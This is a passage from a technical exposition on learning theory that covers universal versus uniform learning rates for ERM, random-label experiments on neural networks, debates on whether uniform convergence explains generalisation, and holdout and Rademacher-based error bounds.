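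| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Training examples | Closer fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50 binary | 0 | 40 to 500 | exponential |
| Threshold | 50 real | 0 | 40 to 500 | 1/n |
| Majority-XOR | 26 binary | 3 | 40 to 1,000 | exponential |
| Threshold-XOR | 25 real, 1 binary | 3 | 40 to 1,000 | 1/n |

They increased the training set in steps of 20 examples. At each size they trained 20 networks for the simpler tasks and 40 for the XOR tasks, and each trained network then classified 2,048 new examples. To compare the exponential and 1/n forms, they plotted the logarithm of the average error against n and the reciprocal of the error against n. The first plot is a straight line if the curve is exponential, and the second is a straight line if it follows 1/n. For the threshold task, the squared correlation was 0.996 for the 1/n form and 0.943 for the exponential. For majority-XOR, it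 was 0.940 for the 1/n form and 0.994 for the exponential.

The evidence for an exponential curve is weaker in the majority-XOR task. Cohn and Tesauro added simulated noise to each fitted curve to see how good a fit to expect, and the results did not clearly favour either form. Part of the measured curve also seemed to fall more slowly than an exponential. For both XOR tasks they used only training-set sizes from 200 upwards, because the curves changed shape there.

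The networks could represent the target functions in all four tasks, so the tasks were realizable, and the authors discarded runs that failed to fit the training examples. The relevant VC rate is therefore 1/n, and the experiments did not test the agnostic rate of 1/√n. On the real-valued tasks, one of the worst-case bounds they plotted was within a small constant factor of the measured error. The VC dimension cannot explain the difference between majority and threshold, because linear classifiers with 50 inputs have a VC dimension of 51 in both cases.

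One proposed explanation was that no network has a tiny but nonzero error rate, which leaves a gap near perfect performance. Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, found no evidence of such a gap. Schuurmans, in *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves*, later gave a different explanation. For a finite class, any learner that fits the training data has an exponential curve on every realizable problem, while for continuous classes no learner can beat a 1/n-type curve on every problem. Linear classifiers on 50 binary inputs form a finite class, but those on real inputs form an infinite one.

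Finiteness alone does not explain why the exponential curve appeared within 500 examples. Some linear classifier differs from the majority rule on just one of about 10¹⁵ possible inputs. The finite-class bound requires enough examples to rule out even that classifier, so it becomes useful only after around 10¹⁸ examples. In 1990 Cohn and Tesauro suggested that training might avoid networks that are almost perfect. Gu and Takahashi, in *Exponential or Polynomial Learning Curves?*, explain some of the exponential curves by treating learning as a series of hypothesis tests, much like the choice between two classifiers.

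### Three agnostic rates for ERM

For agnostic problems, Hanneke and Xu prove that ERM over a class of at least three classifiers has one of three universal rates:

- If H is finite, the rate is exp(−n).
- If H is infinite but has finite VC dimension, the rate is o(1/√n), meaning that √n times the excess risk tends to zero for every distribution, at no common speed.
- If H has infinite VC dimension, the rate is arbitrarily slow or worse.

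These rates describe the worst way of breaking ties between hypotheses with equally few training errors.

An infinite class loses the exponential rate because the differences in risk may have no positive minimum. For thresholds on the natural numbers, if the Bayes classifier answers "no" everywhere, a threshold at k agrees with it on every number below k and first differs from it at k. Hanneke and Xu let the number k occur with probability pₖ and have the label "no" with probability 1/2 + εₖ. With 1/(8εₖ²) examples, the labels at k mislead ERM with probability at least 1/10, unless examples of larger numbers correct the mistake. Hanneke and Xu make the larger numbers rare enough that the sample often contains none of them.

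This fixed distribution includes a hard coin for infinitely many sample sizes, but the probabilities pₖ must add up to at most 1, so they tend to zero. At the sample size where coin k is hard, a mistake adds about 2pₖεₖ to the risk, which is a shrinking fraction of 1/√n. Spacing the hard sample sizes far apart can make this fraction shrink as slowly as one likes. The universal rate is therefore o(1/√n), with no definite faster rate.

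For a fixed distribution, the excess risk of ERM is o(1/√n) whenever the VC dimension is finite. This is because the excess risk is at most of order √(q/n), where q is the probability that ĥ disagrees with a best hypothesis, and q tends to zero as n grows.

The rate can be much better for a particular distribution. Suppose the Bayes classifier is the threshold at 5, and both 4 and 5 occur with positive probability. Every other integer threshold then disagrees with the Bayes classifier at 4 or at 5, so its excess risk is at least some fixed positive amount. ERM's excess risk therefore falls exponentially with the sample size, even though the class is infinite.

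*Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hendel and Feder, 2024) calculates exponents for misspecified problems without label noise. In one example, x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the true label is "yes" only between 0.5 and 0.9. The best threshold is 0.5, with a risk of 0.1. The main alternative is a threshold at 1, which labels almost every x "no" and has a risk of 0.4. ERM can choose this alternative only if at least as many training points lie above 0.9 as between 0.5 and 0.9. With n training points, the probability of this is at most 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.00003 when n is 100. Once the alternative is ruled out, ERM only has to locate the threshold near 0.5, which is as easy as a realizable problem.

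They generalise this, under some milder assumptions, to classes where no hypothesis close to the best one beats it on any input. For small δ, the probability that the excess risk exceeds δ then falls roughly as exp(−n min(δ/4, D)), where D depends on the distribution. The classical bound has δ²/32 in place of the minimum. For δ = 0.01, the new exponent is 800 times as large if D is at least 0.0025, as it is in the example, where D is about 0.105.

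### Littlestone trees and VCL trees

Hanneke and Moran extend the classification from ERM to the best possible learner, which may be improper. Finite classes keep the rate exp(−n). For infinite classes, the best rate depends on two kinds of tree, which can be pictured as question-and-answer games.

In a Littlestone tree, each node is an input and its two branches are the answers "yes" and "no". For every finite path from the top, some hypothesis in H must agree with all the answers along that path. For thresholds between 0 and 1, we can start with the input 1/2. If the answer is "yes", the threshold is at most 1/2, so we ask about 1/4 next. If the answer is "no", we ask about 3/4. We can keep halving the remaining interval forever, so this tree is infinite along every path.

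For thresholds on the natural numbers, the tree must be finite. If the first question is about 1,000 and the answer is "yes", the threshold is one of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, so both answers can remain possible at every node for at most nine further levels. Starting at a larger number allows a deeper tree, but the same reasoning still limits its depth.

A VC-Littlestone (VCL) tree has one input at the top node, two at each node on the next level, then three, and so on. At every level, some classifier in the class must match each combination of labels chosen so far. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so they cannot produce all four labelings of the two inputs at a second-level node. More generally, a class of finite VC dimension cannot have an infinite VCL tree. The class of all classifiers on the natural numbers does have one, since each level can use new numbers.

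Some classes have infinite VC dimension but no infinite Littlestone tree. Bousquet and colleagues divide the inputs into disjoint blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more points, and let each hypothesis answer "yes" on any subset of one block and "no" everywhere else. The class can label every block in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a single "yes" identifies the block and leaves only finitely many hypotheses, so no Littlestone tree can be infinite.

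### Four optimal rates for any learner

The best agnostic rate is one of four, depending on the class H. If H is finite, the rate is exp(−n). If H is infinite, the rate is exp(−o(n)) when H has no infinite Littlestone tree, o(1/√n) when it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, and arbitrarily slow when it has an infinite VCL tree.

| Class | Uniform rate of ERM | Universal rate of ERM | Best universal rate |
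|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classifiers | 1/√n | exp(−n) | exp(−n) |
| Thresholds on the natural numbers | 1/√n | o(1/√n) | exp(−o(n)) |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/√n | o(1/√n) | o(1/√n) |
| Subsets of one block | not learnable | arbitrarily slow or worse | exp(−o(n)) |
| All classifiers on the natural numbers | not learnable | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

The rate exp(−o(n)) is just short of exponential. A learner can achieve exp(−n/ln n), for example, or come still closer to exp(−n), but none reaches exp(−n) on every distribution, because of label noise on rare inputs. Suppose each label is wrong with probability 0.1 and a group of rare inputs has a total probability of 0.001. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten of these inputs, and all ten labels are wrong with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The sample then looks as if a different hypothesis were correct, and a learner that would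 be right if it were must be wrong here. At larger n, even rarer inputs can cause the same problem, so the failure probability shrinks ever more slowly with each added example.

The second and fourth rows show that ERM can be far from optimal for a fixed distribution. Hanneke and Xu illustrate the reason with hypotheses that each predict "yes" at a single natural number. If every label is "no", ERM can choose the hypothesis for any number missing from the sample, including a fairly common one. A better rule predicts "no" everywhere until a "yes" appears in the sample. In the realizable case, this rule has an exponential rate, while ERM's rate is ln(n)/n.

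The learner of Hanneke and Moran trains two predictors and uses held-out examples to choose between them. The first predictor's risk approaches the Bayes risk on every distribution. If H lacks the Bayes classifier, this predictor eventually beats every hypothesis in H, so its excess risk becomes negative. The second predictor is for distributions where L* equals the Bayes risk. Misspecification is therefore the easier case for this learner in the long run, although it can make learning harder for ERM at a given sample size.

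### Learners that are good by only one standard

A learner with the best uniform rate can have a poor universal rate. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) compares the two standards for squared loss. With finitely many predictors, Audibert's star algorithm has the best uniform rate but lacks the exponential universal rate that ERM achieves. ERM, however, does not have the best uniform rate.

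For example, let Y be the result of a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and let H contain only the constant predictions 0.5 and 1. The prediction 0.5 is better because its risk is lower by 0.25. ERM chooses 1 only if at least three quarters of the flips are 1, which has probability at most exp(−n/8). The star algorithm outputs the observed fraction of ones whenever this lies between 0.5 and 1, so its expected excess risk is about 1/(8n), or 0.0000125 for 10,000 flips. The star algorithm did better than ERM when the constants were 0 and 1 and the coin had the worst bias for each n.

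Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that Q-aggregation achieves both an exponential universal rate and the best uniform rate for finite classes. The method weights the predictors by balancing the training error of their weighted average against the average of their separate training errors. For countably infinite classes, they show that no learner can always achieve both rates.

### Why universal rates give no numerical guarantee

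Universal rates explain features of measured learning curves that the VC dimension does not, such as the difference between binary and real inputs. But the constants C and c depend on the unknown distribution, so the rate alone does not determine the excess risk at any sample size.

Even with two classifiers, the constants are hard to estimate when they matter most. Suppose two filters with risks near 0.10 err independently. On 10,000 messages, the difference between their training errors has a standard deviation of 0.0042, so an observed difference of 0.005 is compatible with any Δ from 0 to about 0.013. By the time the sample is large enough to show that Δ is well above zero, ERM is very likely to choose correctly.

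Even for a finite class, the universal rate can be a poor guide to error at realistic sample sizes. Let H contain every classifier on a billion equally likely inputs. Because H is finite, ERM has the universal rate exp(−n). But 10,000 examples give the labels of at most 0.001% of the inputs, and ERM can do no better than guess the rest. The exponential fall begins only when the sample has covered most of the inputs. Similarly, the networks that fit in 100 megabytes form a finite class, so ERM over them has the same universal rate as ERM over two classifiers. Any difference between the two at a realistic sample size appears only in the constants C and c.

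## Uniform convergence and large neural networks

Large neural networks can fit almost any labels on their training examples, including random ones. A class of such networks therefore contains many hypotheses with zero training error, and their risks differ greatly. ERM may return any of them, yet the networks people train in practice usually have low risk. The classical bounds can't explain this, and researchers disagree about whether uniform convergence could explain it if applied differently.

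### Classes that can fit every labelling

If H can produce all 2ⁿ labellings of the sample, its Rademacher complexity is 1 and its VC dimension is at least n, so both classical bounds are vacuous. Better constants would not help, because uniform convergence itself can fail. Suppose that inputs never repeat and that H can label any 2n points in every way. Then for any training sample and any second sample of n examples, some hypothesis labels all of the first correctly and all of the second incorrectly. The largest difference over H between the errors on the two samples is therefore 1. Averaged over samples, this largest difference is at most twice the largest gap over H between risk and training error, so the largest gap averages at least 0.5.

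A network needs surprisingly few weights to fit every labelling. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that 2n + k weights are enough to output any chosen values on n distinct inputs with k features. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(z, 0). The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a direction along which all n inputs have different positions, and number the inputs in that order. The direction takes k weights.
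2. Give the jth hidden unit a cut-off just below the jth input, so that the unit outputs zero on all earlier inputs. The cut-offs take n weights.
3. Set the n output weights in order. The first fixes the value at the first input, the second fixes the value at the second input without changing the first, and so on.

For 50,000 images with 2,352 features each, this comes to 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the experiments on images of this size had 1.2 million.

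### The random-label experiments

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training might never find them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it would on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. They used the same settings as for the true labels. The table gives the error rates without data augmentation or penalties on large weights.

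| Network | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 0% | 18.0% | 0% | 89.9% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

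Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels.

For the first network in the table, the generalisation gap is 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound on the gap that depends only on the class, the sample size and the training procedure has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least about 0.90 for the true labels too. This rules out bounds based on VC dimension and also those based on uniform stability, which doesn't depend on the labels either.

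The experiments also nearly measure the Rademacher complexity directly. In a two-class problem, changing one random label changes the best hypothesis's score by at most 2/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a single perfect fit to 50,000 random labels would give 95% confidence that the complexity is at least 0.989.

Random-label experiments don't directly contradict any bound on excess risk, because excess risk is zero when the labels are random. But they do rule out the usual proof of such bounds, which needs the gap between empirical and true risk to be small for every predictor in the class.

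The part of H that SGD reaches is not simple enough to have a small gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if it were, the high risk on random labels would appear as high training error, and it doesn't. Penalties and similar devices do not restrict the class enough either. Removing data augmentation and the penalty on large weights raised the first network's test error on true labels only from 11% to 14%. With the penalty and dropout, which randomly disables units during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, and that an informative bound must also use something such as the size of the weights or the structure of the data.

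### Norm and margin bounds

Training on real labels might produce smaller weights than training on random labels. If so, one could apply uniform convergence only to networks with weights below a certain size. This approach would follow the example of the Rademacher bound for linear scores, which depends on the length of the weight vector instead of the number of weights.

Size alone means little, since doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles every score and changes no prediction. Norm bounds therefore divide by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For deep networks they typically have the form

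L(h) ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + C × (product of spectral norms) × (distance from initialisation) / (γ√n)

where C covers constants, logarithms, the network's dimensions and the length of the inputs. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. The distance measures how far training has moved the weights from their random starting values, relative to the spectral norms.

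In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how these quantities change with n. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using one example per SGD step. They stopped once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and two of the best-known bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error would fall by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds would rise by a factor of at least 4.8.

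Larger values of γ did not remove the growth, although larger batches made the bounds behave better. The norm bounds replaced the number of weights with quantities that looked smaller but grew with the sample size. The older bounds based on VC dimension shrink as 1/√n, but they are still large for these networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they are of order 5 × 1,024/√n, which is about 21 for 60,000 digits and falls below 1 only at about 26 million digits.

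A small norm also does not reliably indicate low test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST training set exactly with a kernel method, which is linear in a large set of derived features, and chose the solution with the smallest norm. Its norm was about 220 and its test error was 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%.

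### Networks with few active units

Another way to restrict the class is to limit how many hidden units respond to any one input. In September 2026, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, analysed networks with one hidden layer of s ReLU units, of which at most k are active on any input. If W limits the weights and R the length of the inputs, the main term of the Rademacher complexity is at most of order

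WR √(sk/n)

up to a factor of (ln 2n)^(3/2). An earlier bound also grew with the square root of the number of input features. They prove a lower bound that matches apart from the logarithms, so the total width s matters even when each input uses few units.

The proof of the lower bound groups the units into s/k clusters of k units each. Each cluster responds to a different kind of input, and the sign of its output can be chosen freely, so the clusters resemble the shattered points in the VC lower bound. For outputs scaled to a fixed range, a particular bounded loss and sufficiently large biases, the best achievable excess risk is of order √(s/(kn)), again up to logarithms, with s/k in place of the VC dimension.

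The result depends on which inputs the limit covers. Suppose the units have no bias and at most k of them are active on any input in a ball around the origin. For almost every such input x, each nonzero unit is active on either x or −x, so the network can have at most 2k nonzero units and its width no longer matters.

With 10,000 units, 100 active at a time and 10,000 examples, √(s/(kn)) is 0.1. The logarithmic factor raises this to about 3, and a constant from the proof multiplies the result by several hundred. The theorem, which covers only networks with one hidden layer, nearly determines how complexity scales for this class, but it gives no useful numerical guarantee at this sample size.

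### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

All these bounds might be loose because they still cover networks that training would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore considered the smallest class to which one could apply uniform convergence. It contains only the classifiers that the algorithm outputs on samples from the actual distribution, and one may first discard a fraction δ of those samples. They found a linear problem in which even this fails. With n = 10,000 and 10.24 million noise features, it works as follows:

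1. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise features are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and their squares add up to about 32.
2. The algorithm starts with zero weights and adds y times the input for every training example. The signal weights become 2nu. The noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.
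3. On a new example, the signal contributes 4y to the score. The new noise is almost at right angles to the noise in the weights, so it contributes only a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's risk is about 0.00003.
4. On a training example, the noise also matches its own copy in the weights, which adds about 32y. The score is close to 36y, and the training error is zero.
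5. Now reverse the noise in every training example and keep the signal and the label. The score becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as probable as the original. Uniform convergence would require every classifier in the class to have an error on the reversed sample that is close to its risk. The classifier trained on the original sample has an error of 1 on the reversed sample and a risk of 0.00003, so the largest gap between error and risk is almost 1. Discarding up to a quarter of the samples doesn't help, because at least half of all samples remain together with their reversed versions.

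A norm bound is no better. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the bound on the gap is about 1.9. It stays at that value for every sample size if the number of noise features grows in proportion to n.

Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a trained network. The inputs had 1,000 features and lay on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, one for each class. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate the classes, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. The researchers then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives an equally probable sample. The network misclassified all the moved points, even with a training set of 60,000. The researchers conjecture that SGD finds a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training points.

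This result doesn't contradict the theorem that a class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, that theorem concerns learning on all distributions, whereas this result concerns one algorithm and one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open the case where training explicitly penalises large weights.

### Whether both directions matter

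In the linear example, every remaining classifier has very low risk, and uniform convergence fails because one of them has very high error on an unlucky sample. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that this kind of failure is harmless if the aim is to guarantee low risk, which only requires showing that high-risk classifiers are unlikely to have low error on the sample.

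Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limit. They reply that existing techniques bound the gap in both directions, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples. A one-sided bound does hold for their smallest class, but only because every classifier in that class has low risk, which is what the bound was meant to prove. Their example therefore rules out the standard tools for this algorithm, but not every one-sided argument.

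### Bounds that depend only on the fitted model

Bartlett and Long look for an obstacle to guarantees of good performance in linear regression with more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and the algorithm picks the shortest. When the labels are noisy, this predictor also fits the noise. Its risk can still approach the noise level, the lowest possible, if the fitted noise spreads over many directions that barely affect new predictions. This is called benign overfitting.

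Their theorem covers every excess-risk bound that depends only on the fitted predictor, n and δ, that holds for a broad set of distributions, and that doesn't grow too quickly with more data. For some distributions with Gaussian inputs, the true excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, inputs come from a continuous distribution and never repeat, and overfitting is benign. In the second, inputs come from a finite list whose length is proportional to n, so inputs from the sample appear again at test time. The predictor has memorised a noisy label for each input seen exactly once. When such an input reappears with fresh noise, the expected squared error is twice the noise variance instead of equal to it. If the list has n entries, about 37% appear exactly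 once in the sample, so the excess risk is at least about 0.37 times the noise variance.

The shortest exact fit depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each. Bartlett and Long choose the noise in the first situation so that these averages have the same distribution in both. The fitted predictor then does too, apart from a modest adjustment to the sample size. A bound that depends only on the predictor must be large enough for the second situation, so it is far too large for the first.

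### Bounding a nearby predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, respond to Nagarajan and Kolter by applying uniform convergence to a different predictor. They compare ĥ with a surrogate g and split the gap into three parts:

L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ) = [L(ĥ) − L(g)] + [L(g) − L̂(g)] + [L̂(g) − L̂(ĥ)]

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part. The surrogate can have a higher training error than ĥ if it belongs to a better-behaved class.

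One of their examples has the same structure as the reversed noise but is easier to calculate. Inputs are strings of 40 bits, and the classifier errs only on strings that are the exact opposite of a training string. With 10,000 examples, its risk is below 0.00000001, but it gets nearly every example wrong in the equally probable sample of opposites. To build the surrogate, they redraw some bits of each training string at random. Redrawing ten bits reduces the surrogate's expected error on the opposites to about 0.1%. A bound that holds for all surrogates at once requires redrawing more bits. Their formula limits the expected gap of the original classifier to 0.07 with 20 bits redrawn, and to 0.00005 with 30.

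For linear regression, the surrogate is the exact fit with the smallest norm to the same inputs with the label noise removed. Negrea and colleagues show that every class likely to contain the original predictor has a largest expected gap above 1.5 times the noise variance, although the predictor's actual gap approaches the noise variance. The surrogates do converge uniformly under the conditions for benign overfitting that Bartlett, Long and two co-authors found earlier. The noise accounts for the surrogate's higher training error, and the earlier analysis bounds the difference in risk between the two predictors.

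Uniform convergence can therefore still serve as a step in a proof, but this doesn't give a certificate, because nobody can remove the noise from real labels. Most of the proof may also consist of showing that the original predictor and the surrogate have similar risks.

### Comparing only predictors that fit the data

In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) keep the original predictor and restrict the comparison to weight vectors with zero training error on the sample. This excludes the classifiers that made the gap large in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, where a good classifier had a training error of 1. The restriction is familiar from the realizable case, but they apply it to noisy data.

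For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they prove that every weight vector w that fits the data exactly and has length at most B satisfies, with high probability,

L(w) ≤ (1 + small correction) × B² T/n

where T is the average squared length of an input. The correction tends to zero as n grows, which is essential. The training error is zero and the risk cannot fall below the noise variance σ², so a bound with an extra factor of 2 could never approach the true risk.

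To apply this to the shortest exact fit, one needs its length. Fitting the noise adds about σ√(n/T) to the length of the true weight vector w*. Substituting this for B gives a risk of about

(σ + ‖w*‖ √(T/n))²

where ‖w*‖ is the length of w*. If T stays bounded and the inputs vary in enough directions, this tends to σ². With σ² = 0.5, ‖w*‖² = 0.5, T = 1 and n = 10,000, it is 0.51. A refined version ignores a few dominant directions when it calculates T. The theorem also explains more than the analysis with a surrogate does, because it covers every short enough weight vector that fits the data and so identifies small length as the reason for the low risk.

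Koehler and colleagues explain why Bartlett and Long's theorem doesn't rule out their bound. The theorem covers only bounds that don't depend on the training error. When inputs repeat with different noisy labels, no function can fit them all, so the training error is above zero, which shows that the sample came from the finite list.

The proof depends on Gaussian inputs, although Koehler and colleagues see no reason why a similar result should not hold more widely. Its constants are also large. In the refined version they allow for a constant of 66, so with one dominant direction and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only with at least about 32,500 examples. For deep networks, the non-vacuous bounds come from PAC-Bayes and compression arguments.

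### The dispute over classical theory

Hoogland, a proponent of singular learning theory (the study of learning through the geometry of the loss), has argued that the ERM framework itself is at fault. On this view, treating risk as the basic quantity hides the data distribution and leads researchers to focus on bounds that give little insight. Equal risk need not mean similar behaviour, since two classifiers can both be right half the time while giving opposite answers on every input. Uniform convergence adds to the problem because its bounds must hold even for the worst member of the class.

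Pathak, who has written papers on ERM, replied that ERM solves a precisely stated problem, PAC learning, so critics should object to the problem instead, especially its requirement that guarantees hold for the worst distribution. Pathak also disagreed that classical theory fails because it counts redundant parameters. VC dimension depends on the different behaviours of a class on a set of points, so two weight settings that give the same classifier count once. Hoogland accepted the defence of ERM and later called the original criticism outdated.

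Pathak's point about VC dimension is correct, but it doesn't make the bounds informative, as Pathak acknowledges. The random-label experiments show that networks have too many behaviours for that, however many of their weights are redundant. Hoogland's complaint about uninformative bounds applies to the norm bounds that grow while the test error falls. It applies less well to the result of Koehler and colleagues, whose bound is accurate for large n and identifies a cause.

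In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) considers classical theory fully adequate in the limit of unlimited data, where the sample eventually rules out every bad hypothesis. Theory still needs to explain why networks do well on samples that are small relative to what they can express. A network can often fit the correctly labelled MNIST training digits together with randomly labelled test digits, so it can represent bad solutions that fit the training data perfectly. Skalse infers that networks must have an inductive bias, a tendency to select some of the fitting functions over others, and that this bias favours simple functions.

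If a class of two-class networks can fit every labelling of 50,000 images, its VC dimension is at least 50,000. Even if the dimension is exactly 50,000, the VC bound requires about 400 million examples to guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.05, and no learner can guarantee this for every distribution with fewer than about 580,000. With only the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a low error rate therefore has to come from how well the learner's bias matches the images, which the VC dimension does not measure.

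## Bounds calculated from the sample

The most direct way to estimate a trained network's error rate is to test it on labelled examples not used in training. A holdout bound turns the number of errors on those examples into a certificate. Other certificates reuse the training examples but add a penalty for the richness of H. Certifying excess risk is harder than certifying risk because it also requires a lower bound on L*, and testing a single classifier does not measure L*.

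### The holdout bound

Suppose a classifier h makes k errors on m held-out examples. Training fixed h before anyone looked at these examples, so each one is an independent trial with error probability L(h). Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies without a union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ k/m + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

For 1,000 errors on 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.112. The formula doesn't depend on the size of H, so the limit is the same for a threshold rule and a network with a billion weights.

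Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) recommends using the exact binomial distribution of the number of errors instead of Hoeffding's inequality. For each possible risk p, a computer calculates the probability of k or fewer errors in m trials. This probability falls as p rises, and the limit is the largest p for which it is at least δ. If the true risk were 0.105, a sample of 10,000 would contain 1,000 or fewer errors about 5% of the time, so the exact limit is 0.105.

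| Errors on 10,000 held-out examples | Limit from Hoeffding's inequality | Exact binomial limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0122 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.0222 | 0.0118 |
| 1,000 | 0.1122 | 0.1051 |
| 5,000 | 0.5122 | 0.5083 |

Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.0122 in every row, so the exact calculation improves on it most when errors are rare. With no errors, the exact limit is about ln(1/δ)/m, which is 41 times smaller than Hoeffding's.

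The same calculation in the other direction gives a lower limit on risk. In Langford's example, a rule that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. With a 5% chance of failure on each side, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 0.26 to 0.50 for the rule's risk, and the exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47.

Many researchers instead report the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations, as if the errors followed a normal distribution. Langford shows that this can be badly misleading for decision trees on standard data sets. Some intervals extend below 0 or above 1, and a tree with no test errors gets an interval of zero width, as if its risk were known to be zero. The exact limit avoids both faults and leaves almost no room for improvement, because it fails on very nearly a fraction δ of samples unless the risk is tiny.

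### What the holdout bound assumes and costs

The held-out examples must be independent draws from the distribution on which people will use the classifier. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption here. A reader's comment on the blog post *The State of Tight Bounds* gives two medical examples of how it can fail. A developer might validate a prostate cancer detector only on men from the United States and then sell it worldwide. Or the validation set might contain several samples from each patient, which are not independent.

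The choice of classifier also must not depend on the held-out examples. If a developer tests 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best, the union bound requires δ/1,000 in place of δ. If the best classifier makes 1,000 errors, the exact limit then rises from 0.105 to 0.112.

The main drawback is that the held-out examples cannot be used for training. If a developer has 10,000 labelled examples and holds out 1,000, an observed error rate of 10% gives a limit of 0.117. Training on 9,000 examples instead of 10,000 raises the classical bound on excess risk in the running example from 0.046 to 0.049. This increase is small, but the effect can matter more when labels are scarce.

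Developers often test a classifier and then retrain it on all the data. The certificate doesn't cover the retrained classifier, but Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, show how to extend it with unlabelled examples. The retrained classifier can err only where the tested one errs or where the two disagree, and measuring disagreement takes no labels. Suppose the tested classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 held-out examples, and the two classifiers disagree on 200 of 10,000 unlabelled ones. With half of δ for each count, the upper limits on the error and disagreement rates are 0.120 and 0.023, so the retrained classifier's risk is at most their sum, 0.143.

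The same method works with cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and, for each part, trains a classifier on the others and tests it on that part. The parts can't be too small. With one example per part, a correct prediction shows only that the risk is below 1 − δ/(2n), which is useless.

Kääriäinen and Langford also tighten the bound from progressive validation, in which the learner classifies each new example before training on it. The total number of errors then bounds the risk of a classifier picked at random from the sequence the learner produced.

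### Testing a class on random labels

A bound calculated only from the training sample has to account for ERM using that sample to choose from H. For a finite class, replacing δ with δ/|H| in the exact binomial limit does this. With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and a training error of 0.10, the limit is 0.112. The calculation is the same for the best of 1,000 classifiers on a held-out set, because choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on a set of examples is ERM on that set.

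For an infinite class, one can estimate the Rademacher complexity by running ERM on random labels:

1. Replace each training label with the result of a fair coin flip, or equivalently flip each true label with probability 1/2.
2. Run ERM on the relabelled sample and record its training error e.
3. Calculate T = 1 − 2e, which is the best match between H and this set of random labels.

If ERM gets 49.2% of the random labels wrong, T is 0.016. This is the average for threshold rules with 10,000 examples.

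The complexity is the average of T over many relabellings, but one run is enough, because T is rarely far from its average. By the symmetrisation argument, the largest amount by which risk exceeds training error over H is, on average, no greater than the average of T. Replacing one example and its coin flip changes this largest gap by at most 1/n and T by at most 2/n. The difference between them therefore changes by at most 3/n. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

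L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + T + 3√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.037. With a training error of 0.10, the bound for the best threshold rule is about 0.153.

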